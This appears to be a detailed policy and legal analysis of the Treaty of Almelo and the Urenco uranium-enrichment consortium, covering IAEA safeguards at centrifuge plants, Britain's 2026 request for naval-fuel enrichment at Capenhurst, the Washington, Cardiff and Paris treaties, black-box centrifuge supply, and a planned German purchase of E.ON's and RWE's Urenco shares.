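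The Hexapartite Safeguards Project dealt with this problem between 1980 and 1983. Its six states were the three Almelo partners, the United States, Japan and Australia, and the IAEA and Euratom also took part. The participants agreed on a compromise called limited-frequency unannounced access. Inspectors may ask to enter a cascade hall without advance warning, and the operator has to let them in within two hours. They do this four to twelve times a year at a plant with a capacity of up to 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year.

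Two hours gives staff enough time to cover sensitive equipment, but not to remove illicit pipes and restore the original layout. An escort leads the inspectors along an agreed route. They compare the visible piping with what they saw on earlier visits, and they may use radiation detectors on the pipes to check that the gas inside is not highly enriched. They do not see the centrifuge rotors, which spin in closed casings. The inspectors learn how the centrifuges are connected, which is what they need to know, but little about how to build one.

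In the mid-1990s the IAEA also began taking swipe samples. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth and send it to a laboratory, where analysts can measure the enrichment of single microscopic particles. Uranium hexafluoride always leaks a little when workers connect and disconnect equipment, so a plant that has made HEU is very hard to clean completely. Swipes partly make up for infrequent visits, since particles remain after the pipes have gone back to normal. But the laboratory work takes time, so swipes don't reveal a problem quickly.

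The compromise suits today's plants less well in one respect. The project designed its inspection schedule for plants of up to 1,000 tonnes, and all three European plants are now several times larger. Inspectors have more halls to check, and a diversion of a given size is a smaller share of the total.

Rising enrichment levels make verification harder. According to the German government, Gronau may not deliver uranium enriched above 5%, which gives inspectors a simple limit to check. The planned HALEU line at Capenhurst will enrich to just under 20%, a level that already takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade. The German government welcomes the IAEA's efforts to adapt its techniques to these fuels. Until the IAEA does so, inspectors at such a line would have much less time between a diversion and a usable quantity of HEU.

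### Capenhurst after Euratom

Britain joined Euratom in 1973 and left in 2020, though European inspections continued until the end of that year. The treaty needed no new wording for this. Britain was still outside Euratom in 1970, so Article VII(2)(a) names Euratom's system and, separately, the accounting measures "established by the Government of the United Kingdom". That wording also fits the situation after Brexit rather well. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* mistakenly suggests that Euratom safeguards already applied to Britain at the signing.

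Britain's exit from Euratom was still a loss for the Dutch and the Germans. Inspectors from Euratom, to which both countries belong, used to check Capenhurst, and now a British regulator does. The IAEA also inspects there, but under a voluntary offer. Germany and the Netherlands must place all their civil nuclear material under safeguards, whereas Britain offers a list of facilities from which the IAEA chooses which to inspect, and may withdraw material from the arrangement for reasons of national security.

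Article VII gives the partners their own right to consultations and "exchanges of visits" so that they can satisfy themselves that each other's procedures work. Dutch and German officials could use this to look more closely at Capenhurst. If they were dissatisfied, the Joint Committee could decide on changes, but Britain has a vote there and could refuse.

The Euratom treaty exempts material that a member state is processing for defence, and France uses this exemption. Even if Britain had stayed in Euratom, its military production, including any for a submarine programme, would therefore have been outside European inspection.

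### Fuel for reactors that make tritium

The line between civil and military use had already caused trouble over power reactors in the United States. Tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen, increases the explosive yield of a nuclear warhead. Half of it decays in about twelve years, so the American government has to keep replacing it. Since 2003 the government has produced tritium at Watts Bar, a Tennessee power station that also sells electricity and belongs to a federal utility, the Tennessee Valley Authority. Operators place rods containing lithium among the fuel, and neutrons from the splitting uranium turn some of the lithium into tritium.

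The dispute is about whether Urenco may enrich the uranium for such a reactor. American officials have generally held that it may not. They say uranium under a foreign pledge of peaceful use cannot fuel a reactor while it makes tritium for weapons. They apply this to Urenco's New Mexico plant too, because the agreement that allowed the technology into the United States restricts it to peaceful purposes. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the administration for Congress, called for a review of this position. The Energy Department has meanwhile diluted old American highly enriched uranium to obtain fuel free of any such pledge.

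The wording of the Treaty of Almelo favours allowing the sale. Article VI(1) protects against the spread of nuclear weapons to states without them, and the United States has had them since 1945. Article VI(2) concerns weapons-grade uranium, while fuel for Watts Bar contains less than 5% uranium-235. The tritium comes from lithium that Urenco did not supply. On this reading, Urenco would be selling ordinary reactor fuel, and the customer would be responsible for whatever else it does in the reactor.

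The British, Dutch and German legal positions are hard to separate because the three governments dealt with the proposal in the Joint Committee, whose papers remain secret after the Laka Foundation's failed court case. Dutch export policy does show where a difficulty arises. Under the conditions in a government letter of December 2019, published by the Tweede Kamer, nuclear material can be sent outside the European Union only if the receiving government guarantees civil end use and the material stays under IAEA supervision for as long as that country has jurisdiction over it.

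Generating electricity at Watts Bar is a civil use, but the same uranium also supplies the neutrons that make the tritium, so anyone who guarantees civil end use has to ignore the tritium production. The stricter American reading is therefore more convincing wherever an agreement contains the words "peaceful" or "civil". Article VI of the Treaty of Almelo contains neither word, so the stricter result has to come from the agreement on the New Mexico plant or from conditions on an export licence.

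### The British request

British submarine reactors run on weapons-grade uranium. Britain made highly enriched uranium (HEU) for military use at the Capenhurst diffusion plant until 1962. After that, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, its only source was the United States, which supplied it under a 1958 defence agreement. The United States ended all HEU production in 1992 and has supplied its own navy with uranium left over from its weapons programme. It no longer has a plant that can make HEU, although it has ordered a pilot plant from BWXT. The panel thinks Britain wants to make its own HEU because of doubts about future American supplies.

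On 6 November 2024, the British government announced that it was exploring how to "re-establish a nuclear fuel cycle for reactor fuel for defence purposes" and would talk to industry about it (UK Parliament, *Defence Nuclear Enterprise*, 2024). It promised to respect the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Britain's voluntary 1995 moratorium on fissile material for weapons.

On 29 June 2026 Urenco disclosed that the government had formally asked for its support. Wyputta (2026), in *Schleichende Militarisierung von Urenco* for the German daily taz, reported that Urenco had confirmed the request concerned Capenhurst. Neither Urenco nor the government has published the enrichment level, the quantity or who would own the plant. The panel expects the plant to produce weapons-grade uranium, because the present British submarines need it. It also expects a separate building with centrifuges from ETC, the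 joint venture of Urenco and the French firm Orano.

This project is easy to confuse with the civil HALEU line at the same site. The government awarded Urenco £196 million for that line in May 2024, according to the UK Government's *Statement on civil nuclear fuel use*. In a separate document, *Civil nuclear fuel use* (2026), ministers committed that civil reactors in Britain would use uranium enriched to no more than 20%. Uranium enriched above that level at Capenhurst would therefore have no civil customer in Britain.

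Military enrichment has a precedent at Capenhurst. In the late 1970s the British government decided to resume it there with centrifuges. The government first wanted highly enriched uranium, but in 1982 it settled for uranium enriched to an intermediate level, which the United States would enrich further. The plant, A3, opened in 1985 and worked for the Ministry of Defence until 1993. Urenco later took it over and converted it to enrich uranium for reactor fuel. In junge Welt's *Den Haag hängt mit drin*, the Laka Foundation recalls that the state company BNFL enriched uranium for the military on the site while Urenco enriched it for civil customers.

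Britain has already used centrifuges at Capenhurst for military purposes without ending the partnership. The new request goes further because Britain is asking for the joint company's help, and the product would probably be weapons-grade uranium.

### The Dutch and German answers

Dutch foreign minister Berendsen wrote to parliament on the day of Urenco's announcement. His letter, *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2026), stated that Britain had reserved the right, when the partners founded Urenco, to use the company's technology for national defence. He added that Urenco was bound to cooperate, that its involvement was compatible with international law, and that the British plan contributed to the collective security of the Netherlands and its allies. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, an accompanying memo described the request as compatible with both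 the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Almelo, and withheld further details because of the nature of the subject. The cabinet gave no sign that it would ask parliament for approval.

Some newspapers made the minister's claim more definite. For example, junge Welt reported that Britain had got a clause into the Treaty of Almelo that allows enrichment for military purposes in special cases. The treaty's seventeen articles, as Her Majesty's Stationery Office published them, contain no such clause and do not mention submarines, naval reactors or national defence. Berendsen cited no article. Britain may have made its reservation in a letter or in confidential minutes, but the panel could not tell whether anyone had written it down at the time.

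The difference between a right and a gap in a prohibition matters because, if the treaty merely fails to forbid naval fuel, Britain may try to make it, but that does not by itself oblige anyone to help. Berendsen's statement that Urenco is bound to cooperate therefore needs a firmer basis. Apart from the reservation itself, Article III might provide one. It obliges the joint companies to do their best to meet enrichment orders from customers in the treaty states, and requires them to meet those orders if the customer's country provides any missing finance. The article does not exclude armed forces as customers. But it covers orders for enrichment services, so it applies much more clearly to a British order for uranium enriched by Urenco than to a request for help with a separate British plant. Even for such an order, the partners could object that the companies exist to exploit the centrifuge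 commercially.

junge Welt also reported that the Dutch government had agreed to let Urenco supply the British forces from 1 September. The minister's letter contains no such date. Nobody could build and license a plant for HEU in two months, so if the date is right, it probably marks the start of cooperation and not of deliveries. The Dutch government assured the public that only Capenhurst would be involved.

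The German government took longer to comment. The panel had noted its silence, but by 13 August the government had told taz that Britain did not intend to use uranium enriched in Germany. Wyputta pointed out that this left open whether the British plant would use know-how from Gronau or machines from ETC, and whether Germany could veto the project. The assurance covers the least likely German contribution, because Gronau enriches uranium to at most 5% for reactor fuel, and Britain can get that from Capenhurst. The German engineers who improve the centrifuges would be harder to replace.

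### Does the treaty permit naval fuel?

Those who think it does can rely on most of the operative text. Article VI limits its bans to non-nuclear-weapon states and to explosives. Article III stops the three governments from enriching uranium commercially outside the collaboration, and the panel argues that making fuel for one's own navy is not commercial. The history of the A3 plant also supports this interpretation, because the partnership continued through eight years of military production next door. If the Dutch account of a British reservation is correct, the partners knew from the beginning that they were leaving this possibility open.

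Critics point to the purpose of the enterprise. The treaty's preamble refers to fuelling nuclear power stations and to European economic integration, and Article I requires the joint companies to exploit the centrifuge "on a commercial basis". According to junge Welt, the Laka Foundation accuses Berendsen of giving up the principle of strict separation between civil and military nuclear energy. Even the panel, which finds no legal bar to a separate plant, considers military production by Urenco itself incompatible with the consortium's founding principles.

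Under international law, governments must read a treaty's words in the light of its object and purpose. This rule helps to interpret doubtful wording, but it does not normally create a prohibition that the drafters left out. The critics therefore have a good case against a military production line that Urenco would own and run, because Article I defines what the joint companies are for. Their case against a British state plant is mostly political. Dutch and German citizens have long heard that Urenco is a civil company, and the partners may feel bound by this even without a treaty obligation.

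Article IV(2) gives the critics a better legal argument than they seem to have used. Unless the partners agree otherwise, a government may use information received under the treaty only for the purposes of the collaboration. If the British government received Dutch or German know-how this way, it would need the partners' consent to use it in a military plant. The panel considers only Article VI when it concludes that Almelo would not restrict Britain's military use of shared information. Britain could reply that the collaboration's stated purpose is to enrich uranium, without specifying who may use the uranium. It could also buy finished machines from ETC without receiving the designs, or cite the old reservation as the partners' agreement.

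Verification is a problem under either reading. If Urenco made the HEU, compliance with Article VI(2) would depend entirely on the material's purpose, and somebody would have to check that it went into reactors and not warheads. Yet Britain could withdraw the material from IAEA safeguards once it was for military use. The panel thinks that Almelo would keep the Capenhurst plant on the list for inspection, but inspectors could not follow the material after it left their control. Article VII would not cover a separate plant, and the Laka Foundation fears that nobody would then supervise how far the British enrich.

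Britain has its own reason to allow some checks. France fuels its submarines with LEU, and Russia is thought to use HEU below weapons grade, so neither makes weapons-grade uranium for its navy. Britain would be making the same material for its navy that its moratorium keeps out of new weapons. The panel argues that the moratorium will remain credible only if Britain can show that none of this uranium goes into warheads. Inspectors would have to verify this without learning the secrets of a naval fuel core, which is harder than inspecting pipes in a cascade hall.

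### What each partner could block

The partners' powers depend on whether the plant belongs to Urenco. If it does, the Joint Committee must approve the site of any major installation and any change to the companies' founding documents, so the Netherlands and Germany each have a veto. If Britain builds outside Urenco, the committee has no explicit power to deny centrifuges to a treaty member. Neither does the committee under the 2005 Treaty of Cardiff, which brought France into the centrifuge business through ETC. But according to the panel, Cardiff's guarantee of supply would not cover a military plant, so ETC would not have to sell the centrifuges.

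| Partner | Plant owned by Urenco | Separate British plant with ETC machines |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Veto in the Joint Committee | Votes as owner of a third of Urenco; export licences for centrifuges made at Almelo |
| Germany | Veto in the Joint Committee | No shares of its own; export licences for German equipment and know-how |
| France | No seat in the Almelo committee, but influence over new machines through Orano | Orano's half of ETC |

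The panel believes that the Netherlands, Germany or France could stop the supply by telling its representatives in ETC how to vote. This is most plausible for France, because Orano owns half of ETC. Urenco owns the other half, and the Dutch state owns only a third of Urenco. Whether that is enough depends on the companies' voting rules. The German government owns no shares, so it would have to persuade E.ON and RWE. A decision within ETC would be an internal company matter, so parliaments might never hear about it.

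Export licences look like a more direct tool for the Dutch and the Germans. Centrifuges from Almelo need a Dutch licence to reach Capenhurst, and a minister could refuse one without winning a company vote. But the Dutch government has already endorsed the project, and a refusal would be awkward if the same factory had to supply Urenco's civil expansion in England. The panel thinks France is extremely unlikely to object, because France's own enrichment plant uses ETC centrifuges and supplies uranium for naval reactors.

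If all the partners refused, Britain could still try to build centrifuges at home. That would take years, and if the design drew on shared information, the other partners would have grounds for complaint under Article IV(2). But they could not count on a ruling, because Britain could keep the case from arbitrators by objecting on security grounds, and submarine fuel would give it a real security reason to object.

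By mid-November 2026 the German federal government was planning to buy into Urenco for about €4 billion. Bauchmüller, Hulverscheidt and Ismar, in *Bund plant Milliardeneinstieg bei Atomkonzern Urenco*, connect the plan with the modernisation of Britain's nuclear deterrent. Wyputta (2026), in *Heftige Kritik an Urenco-Verstaatlichung*, reports criticism from many sides, including from the minister responsible for nuclear oversight in North Rhine-Westphalia, the state that supervises Gronau.

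## Admitting new host states without handing over the technology

No fourth state has joined the Treaty of Almelo since 1970. Article IX lets the three governments conclude joint agreements with other states after the Joint Committee has considered the terms, and they have used separate treaties for newcomers. The United States got a plant under the Treaty of Washington, and the Treaty of Paris covers further plants there. France got the use of the centrifuges under the Treaty of Cardiff, when the French company Areva (now Orano) took half of ETC, the centrifuge manufacturer. Neither newcomer received a seat on the Joint Committee, and no clause requires anyone to teach a host state how to build a centrifuge.

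| | Washington | Cardiff | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 24 July 1992 | 12 July 2005 | 24 February 2011 |
| In force | 1 February 1995 | 1 July 2006 | 31 January 2012 |
| Parties | The three Almelo states and the United States | The three Almelo states and France | All five |
| Subject | Urenco's plant in the United States | ETC, and French plants that use its machines | Other American plants with ETC machines that Urenco or Areva owns |
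| Supervision | Security agencies consult; no committee | Quadripartite Committee, unanimous | Security agencies consult; no committee |
| Disputes | Consultation only | Arbitration, unless a government objects on security grounds | Consultation only |

### Washington: a plant for the United States

American regulators needed some of Urenco's classified information before they could license a plant, so Urenco had to share it before sending any centrifuges. In April 1990 the four governments agreed that Urenco could pass on the information it needed to obtain the licences (Tractatenblad, 1990). The Treaty of Washington, printed in Tractatenblad's *Overeenkomst tussen het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden, de Bondsrepubliek Duitsland* (1992), then set the conditions for the plant.

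Under Article III, the imported machines, the plant, the uranium in it and any plutonium a reactor later makes from that uranium "shall only be used for peaceful, non-explosive purposes". The Treaty of Almelo has no such general restriction, so the United States accepted a stricter limit on this plant than the three partners had placed on their own plants.

The scope of the promise is less clear. Garvey (2012), in *Peaceful Use Restrictions on Uranium Enriched at the Urenco Uranium Enrichment Facility*, a memo for a member of Congress, finds two possible readings. The broad reading bars any military use of the uranium, however indirect. The narrow reading covers only uranium and plutonium, not other reactor products such as tritium. The broad reading makes the separate mention of plutonium redundant and might even prohibit selling electricity to a military base. The narrow reading conflicts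 with the US Energy Department's own practice.

The treaty counts information built into centrifuge equipment as classified, so the rules on secrets cover the machines as well as the drawings. Classified information goes first to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which must protect it at least as well as the Europeans do. The NRC may not lower the classification without the consent of the "Tripartite Agency", a role the three countries' security agencies take in turn. The US government may not use the information for any other purpose without written consent from the three governments, and it may not pass the technology to a country outside the treaty. If a secret leaks, the NRC must tell the Europeans without delay, but only the American authorities can prosecute, as each host does under the original security rules.

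Secrets also had to travel the other way. American law can classify operating data from a centrifuge plant in the United States as "Restricted Data", a category of nuclear secrets, even if the machines are European. Urenco therefore needed a way to see data from its own plant, and the treaty's annex provides one:

1. Urenco writes a guide to the classified data it expects, based on its European plants and including their rarest failures. The US government has to accept the guide.
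2. A classification officer at the plant, whom the NRC has approved, compares data with the guide before they go to Urenco.
3. If something does not fit, the officer holds it back for the US government to assess. American officials then consult Urenco and the three governments without showing them the data, and Urenco can try to prove that it already knows what they contain.
4. The NRC audits a random sample of what Urenco has received, every year or at some other interval.

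The procedure can therefore prevent Urenco from learning something new about its own centrifuges, though the negotiators considered this a remote possibility. They also acknowledged that the checks had limits, since Urenco's engineers would see some of the data while giving technical support at the plant.

### Building and expanding Eunice

The treaty envisaged a joint venture between Urenco and American firms. They first chose a site in Louisiana, but local opponents fought the project and the company gave up there in 1998. New Mexico offered support, and construction began near Eunice in 2006, according to Power Magazine's *America’s Only Commercial Uranium Enricher Is Privately Building a New Plant*. The plant started enriching uranium in 2010, 18 years after the treaty was signed, and made its first delivery in March 2012. Urenco now owns it, although the licensed operator is still called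 Louisiana Energy Services.

Urenco's *USA* gives the plant's capacity as 4.3 million separative work units (SWU) a year, which is about a third of American demand. An expansion now under way will add 700,000 SWU in eight cascades; the fifth started on 22 June 2026, and the company expects to finish by early 2027 (Urenco, 2026). Urenco also plans a new plant on the same site with another 2.1 million SWU. It plans to start construction in 2029, bring the first cascades into production in 2032 and install the last in 2036. The US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, attended the groundbreaking ceremony, according to World Nuclear News' *Urenco breaks ground for new enrichment capacity*.

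These projects would raise Eunice's capacity above 7 million SWU, more than the 6.6 million planned for Almelo. Urenco's largest plant would then be in a country that has no vote in the Joint Committee.

The NRC has already licensed the site for up to 10 million SWU, so Urenco needs no new licence for the extra capacity. The treaty may become a problem before the licence does. Its initial 30-year term ended in early 2025, with an automatic 15-year extension unless one side gave notice. Nothing suggests that either side did, so the treaty should run until early 2040. Most of the working life of the cascades that Urenco installs in 2036 would fall after that. The promises on peaceful use, safeguards and secrecy continue for as long as the equipment remains in the United States, but the article under which the Europeans permit technology transfers would expire with the treaty. The governments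 would probably need a new agreement before ETC could replace the machines.

### Cardiff: France and the company that makes the centrifuges

Areva wanted to replace its diffusion plant as soon as possible. Urenco had put its centrifuge development and manufacturing into ETC, and Areva bought into that company rather than into Urenco. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the Governments of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2007) gives the four governments joint supervision of ETC.

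Their representatives meet in a Quadripartite Committee, which works much like the Joint Committee but has a narrower task. It approves changes in the control of ETC and the sites of its factories, and decides whether centrifuge technology may leave the four countries. It has no authority over where Urenco or Areva enriches uranium or who buys the product. France can therefore block a sale of centrifuges to a fifth state, but not a sale of Urenco's reactor fuel. The Treaty of Cardiff also forbids the governments from using it to impede the Treaty of Washington, so France could not use its new veto to stop the supply of centrifuges to the plant at Eunice.

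France accepted almost the same peaceful-use terms as the original partners. French plants with ETC technology may not make weapons-grade uranium for explosives, a ban that again does not cover naval fuel. France's inspection rule is stricter than the American one. Any such French plant "shall be placed and remain" under IAEA safeguards, whereas the United States only had to put its plant on a list of eligible sites and use its "best endeavors" to have it inspected like the European plants.

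France also gave up the right to develop commercial centrifuges on its own. It must offer any such research, and later the results, to ETC first, much as the original partners must offer theirs to the joint company. The governments must hold Urenco and Areva to the same rule, whereas under Almelo it applies only to governments.

The security annex to the Treaty of Cardiff spells out the rule on citizens of other countries, which the Dutch had failed to apply to Khan. Even cleared citizens of the four countries must have a need to know. The agencies must count their secret documents once a year. Unlike the original rules, the annex also requires the agency concerned to investigate any leak and report its findings and corrective action to the other three.

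### Two competitors with one supplier

Urenco and Areva agreed to share ownership of a centrifuge maker, ETC, while continuing to compete for enrichment customers. According to Carnegie Endowment (2013), ETC owns and controls all the classified and proprietary know-how that Urenco uses to design, develop and make centrifuge plants. The preamble to the Treaty of Paris differs slightly, describing Urenco's original technology as licensed to ETC. In either case, ETC has the know-how, and Urenco and Areva are both its owners and its customers.

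Under the Treaty of Cardiff, owning shares in ETC does not give anyone access to classified information. Areva owns half of ETC, for example, but this does not entitle an Areva director to see ETC's rotor designs. Someone can still get clearance for a particular secret, but only if they need it for their job running a plant.

The treaty also prevents either owner from using its half of the votes to delay a competitor's new plant. Urenco and Areva are both entitled to as many centrifuges as they certify they need, and the governments must ensure that ETC does not discriminate between customers or plants in the four countries.

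A shared supplier can still weaken competition, because orders for centrifuges reveal how much capacity a company is planning. When the European Commission examined the joint venture in 2004, it worried that the two owners would coordinate their expansion through ETC. It approved the deal after they agreed to give up some veto rights and strengthen the barriers against passing on commercial information.

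The governments must help ETC obtain any centrifuge technology that arises from the plants using its machines. No clause requires ETC to explain its designs in return, so customers can help improve the centrifuge without learning how to make one.

### Paris: more plants in the United States

The Treaty of Washington covered only Urenco's American plant, not the one Areva wanted to build in Idaho. Areva never built it, but the governments had already concluded the Treaty of Paris, which the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the Government of the United States of America* (2012) reproduces. The treaty expressly excludes the facility at Eunice. The exclusion presumably also covers Urenco's new plant there, since it will share the site and the licence, though the text does not address extensions.

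Most of the terms repeat those of the Washington agreement, including the restriction to peaceful, non-explosive purposes. The main addition concerns the rivalry between the two enrichment companies. Technology can go back only to where it came from, whether France or the Almelo states. Nationality also limits who can see data inside ETC. Suppose that centrifuges at a new American plant fail in a way that Urenco has seen before but Areva has not. ETC may receive the data if they contain nothing new to it, but its French employees may not see them. British, Dutch and German staff face the same restriction when Areva has seen the failure before and Urenco has not. These rules protect American secrets and keep the two companies apart, but they make it harder for ETC's engineers to learn from each other.

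Orano may now use the treaty for the kind of project its negotiators appear to have had in mind, a French-owned plant in the United States with ETC centrifuges. The $5 billion plant, planned for Oak Ridge, Tennessee, would have a licensed capacity of 7.4 million SWU a year. In January 2026 the US Energy Department awarded Orano $900 million for the project, and the NRC aims to decide on the licence by 30 April 2027.

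### How black-box supply works

The rules in the three treaties and the practice at Eunice show how black-box supply works, although none of the treaties uses that term or describes the whole process.

1. **Manufacture.** ETC designs and makes the machines, and no treaty promises a new host a centrifuge factory.
2. **Installation.** The supplier's specialists do the sensitive work. At Eunice an American subsidiary of ETC assembled and installed the centrifuges.
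3. **Operation.** The plant's own staff run the cascades. They see flows, pressures and failures, but the rotors spin inside closed casings. Staff who need classified data must have clearance.
4. **Maintenance.** Local workers can look after pumps, pipes and electrical equipment. They can leave failed centrifuges in place, unopened. ETC or Urenco can send engineers for other problems.
5. **Regulation.** The host's regulator learns more than most of the plant's staff, since the suppliers must give it the information it needs to license the plant and protect its secrets. It may not use this for anything else. IAEA inspectors can look at the piping under the access rules for cascade halls.
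6. **Removal.** The treaties do not say who takes the old machines away, and they do not require their return to Europe. Urenco will start refurbishing the older cascades at Eunice in 2027 and is constructing a building to hold the equipment it removes until disposal, according to World Nuclear News' *More new capacity online at US uranium enrichment plant*.

Eunice is a mild case of this arrangement, because Urenco owns the plant and can choose its managers. Orano's plant at Tricastin in France is closer to the usual idea of a black box because its operator did not develop the machines, although the operator's parent company owns half of the manufacturer.

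The treaties contain no specific rule for a host that seizes a plant. The promises on peaceful use and secrecy would remain in force, but under the Washington and Paris treaties the other governments could only request consultations. The Cardiff treaty provides for arbitration, subject to the same security objection as under Almelo. The suppliers could withdraw their engineers and stop delivering machines, but the existing cascades would keep running, as they would at a European plant.

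A US seizure of the Eunice plant would do little to spread nuclear weapons, because the United States already has them and its own centrifuge technology. A host state with neither would gain much more from seizing a plant, because it could use the centrifuges to enrich uranium for weapons without knowing how to build a centrifuge. Inspectors might detect this, but other governments would still have to stop it.

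The host could also cut some centrifuges open to learn their dimensions and materials. With enough time, a capable industry might copy the machines. The host would learn less about how to make thousands of rotors that spin for decades without breaking. A supplier could design centrifuges to destroy themselves when opened, but none of the treaties requires this.

### Partnership or black-box supply?

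The main argument for black-box supply is that it limits leaks. Khan and Schaab both obtained secrets through companies that worked on designing or making centrifuges, not through an ordinary plant operator. If that work stays at ETC, a new host adds fewer people who could reveal how to build the machines. Admitting France as a partner expanded access more, because French citizens can work at ETC and a fourth national agency now handles its secrets. The stricter rules in the Treaty of Cardiff reduce the risk of leaks, but they depend on all four agencies applying them.

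Through partnership, the suppliers got a promise from France not to develop a rival centrifuge. France already had a large enrichment business and the industry to attempt one. The American government made no such promise and is paying for alternatives. Centrus, an American company, began manufacturing centrifuges in December 2025 for an expansion in Ohio and expects its first new capacity in 2029. The Energy Department has also awarded $900 million each to Centrus and the start-up General Matter for more highly enriched fuel. The department is funding alternatives partly because it reads the peaceful-use promise strictly. Withholding the technology kept the design secret but also gave the United States a reason to build its own.

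The United States depends on foreign enrichment and foreign centrifuges. American reactor owners bought 15 million SWU in 2024, and only 19% of it came from American plants. The last exemptions from the American ban on Russian uranium end on 1 January 2028. Eunice's next expansion needs machines from ETC, and the new cascades average about 87,500 SWU each, compared with about 67,000 for the 64 now running. A host that lost access to new centrifuges would therefore miss out on improvements as well as added capacity.

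Urenco depends on the host too. Before construction, the suppliers have more leverage because they can refuse to deliver unless the host accepts their conditions. After Urenco had spent about $5 billion in New Mexico, it also had a lot to lose from a dispute. The NRC could suspend the plant's licence much faster than a halt in centrifuge deliveries would reduce the plant's output. The imbalance would be smaller if the host also owned part of the supplier, as France does through Orano, because the host would lose money by damaging the partnership.

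Resentment is harder to judge from these examples. The United States has accepted being a customer without much visible complaint, and France got half of the manufacturer, but both already had nuclear weapons and decades of experience with enrichment. A country with neither might see a sealed plant as a sign that the suppliers did not trust it. Brazil refused to have a plutonium store partly outside its own law and might have objected to foreign control of a centrifuge hall for the same reason.

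For such a host, black-box supply is still the safer choice for the suppliers, provided IAEA inspections are in place before the first machine arrives. Full partnership would give it the means to build a second, secret plant, which is harder to detect than misuse of a known one. The suppliers could instead offer it a financial share and guaranteed deliveries. They could also give it a vote on exports, as France has, because the Treaty of Cardiff already separates ownership of ETC from access to its designs.

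## Changing owners and leaving the treaty

The British government, E.ON and RWE have all wanted to sell their shares in Urenco, but none has managed to yet. Selling is hard because an owner needs the consent of several governments. In November 2026 several newspapers reported that the German state planned to buy the third of Urenco that E.ON and RWE own. A government can leave the Treaty of Almelo without anyone's consent by giving a year's notice, but the treaty does not specify who then gets the plants or the knowledge.

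### Who has to agree to a sale

If E.ON and RWE found an American buyer for their one-third stake in Urenco, the Joint Committee would have to approve the sale, because Article II(5)(e) lets it decide on any change in the "composition" of the joint companies. Britain, the Netherlands or Germany could block the sale in the committee, even though the German government owns no shares.

The treaty does not define "composition". The two utilities hold their third of Urenco through Uranit UK Limited, according to AWP's *Bund könnte Eons und RWEs Anteil an Urenco für 4 Milliarden Euro*. If they sold their interest in Uranit, Urenco's list of shareholders would not change. The governments would be unlikely to accept having no say in such a sale, because any owner could then avoid the rule by selling a holding company. Urenco could ask the committee for a ruling, but that would also have to be unanimous.

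The American buyer would probably have to be Germany's nominee under Article I(3). The article does not require a nominee to come from the country that nominates it, so Germany could choose an American firm. Its partners could still vote against the change, but they would find it harder to stop the German state from holding the stake itself, because the article gives each state that right.

Owners of a private company often also agree that if one of them wants to sell, the others may refuse the buyer or buy the shares first. According to *E.ON- und RWE-Aktie*, an article on an investors' website, a sale of the German third would probably need the consent of the British and Dutch owners.

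Investment law also applies. Under Britain's National Security and Investment Act, anyone buying more than 25% of a company in the civil nuclear sector has to notify the government first, and ministers can prohibit the purchase. A buyer of only E.ON's sixth would stay below that threshold, but ministers could still step in if the purchase brought material influence over Urenco. The Netherlands and Germany also have screening laws. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to consent before control of the Eunice licence passes to somebody else, even indirectly. France might have a say too, because the committee under the Treaty of Cardiff approves changes in the control of ETC, which Urenco half owns. Selling all of Urenco would clearly change that control, but selling a third might not.

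### Why the earlier sales failed

In 2009 Gordon Brown's government, which was trying to reduce the public debt, put the British third on a list of assets to sell. The next government took up the plan. In April 2013 the business ministry announced that it would sell some or all of the shares, according to Reuters' *UK says to proceed with plans to sell Urenco stake*. Its Dutch and German partners had agreed, and it had hired Morgan Stanley as adviser, but it had not decided how much to sell or when.

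E.ON and RWE had a different reason. Germany had decided in 2011 to close its reactors, and a uranium enrichment company no longer fitted their plans.

The Dutch cabinet was prepared to accept a sale if the owners first made sure that non-proliferation, safety and the supply of fuel would remain protected. This was a reasonable demand. After a complete sale the governments would still have had the Joint Committee, export licences and criminal law, but the British and Dutch states would have lost their votes at shareholders' meetings and known less about the company's plans.

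The owners spent years negotiating a new structure for the company. *Umbau scheitert an RWE und E.ON* reported that the talks collapsed in November 2016, when E.ON and RWE declared that they could not agree to anything that reduced Urenco's value and made a sale almost impossible. Their objection makes commercial sense, because a buyer will pay less for a company if governments keep more rights over it. The governments also had no easy way to impose a structure, because the committee's directives bind the joint companies, but Article II(7) does not mention their shareholders.

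The utilities therefore kept shares they did not want. At E.ON's annual meeting in May 2023, Thomas Deser of the fund manager Union Investment called the stake a dark spot on the company's increasingly white sustainability record. The chief executive, Leonhard Birnbaum, replied that E.ON kept the matter under review but could consider a sale only with the federal government's consent (Käckenhoff, 2023, *E.ON*). He added that some of those responsible did not seem to mind that RWE and E.ON owned the shares. That is plausible, since the German government had a veto in the Joint Committee without having to invest in the company.

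### The German purchase plan of 2026

On 12 November 2026 the budget committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, met to finish the 2027 budget. During the session a new item was added, €4 billion to buy and hold stakes in energy companies. *Bundeshaushalt 2027*, by Bauchmüller, Höhne and colleagues, reports that this surprised some of the committee's members. The budget document did not name a company. *Die Welt* linked the money to Urenco the same evening, according to Nieuws.nl's *Duitsland wil belang in uraniumverrijker Urenco kopen* (2026).

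The next day Reuters' *L'Allemagne envisagerait de racheter les participations de RWE et d'E.ON* cited three people familiar with the plan. One said that Germany had already discussed it with Britain and the Netherlands and that the deal would not close before mid-2027. Realtid's *Tysklands energiplan*, relaying the German business paper *Handelsblatt*, adds that Britain, wanting Urenco to stay under European control, had asked Germany to act. There had also been interest from the United States, and Germany had quickly agreed to take the shares to prevent an American takeover.

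The evidence for these claims varies a good deal.

| Claim | Evidence in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| The budget committee approved €4 billion for stakes in energy companies | Official budget documents |
| The money is for the E.ON and RWE shares | Unnamed sources of *Die Welt*, *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and Reuters |
| Germany has consulted Britain and the Netherlands | One unnamed source of Reuters |
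| Britain asked Germany to buy | Unnamed government sources of *Handelsblatt* |
| Someone in the United States wanted a stake | Unnamed government sources of *Handelsblatt* |
| Urenco's growing military work makes the utilities uneasy | Unnamed sources of *Die Welt* |

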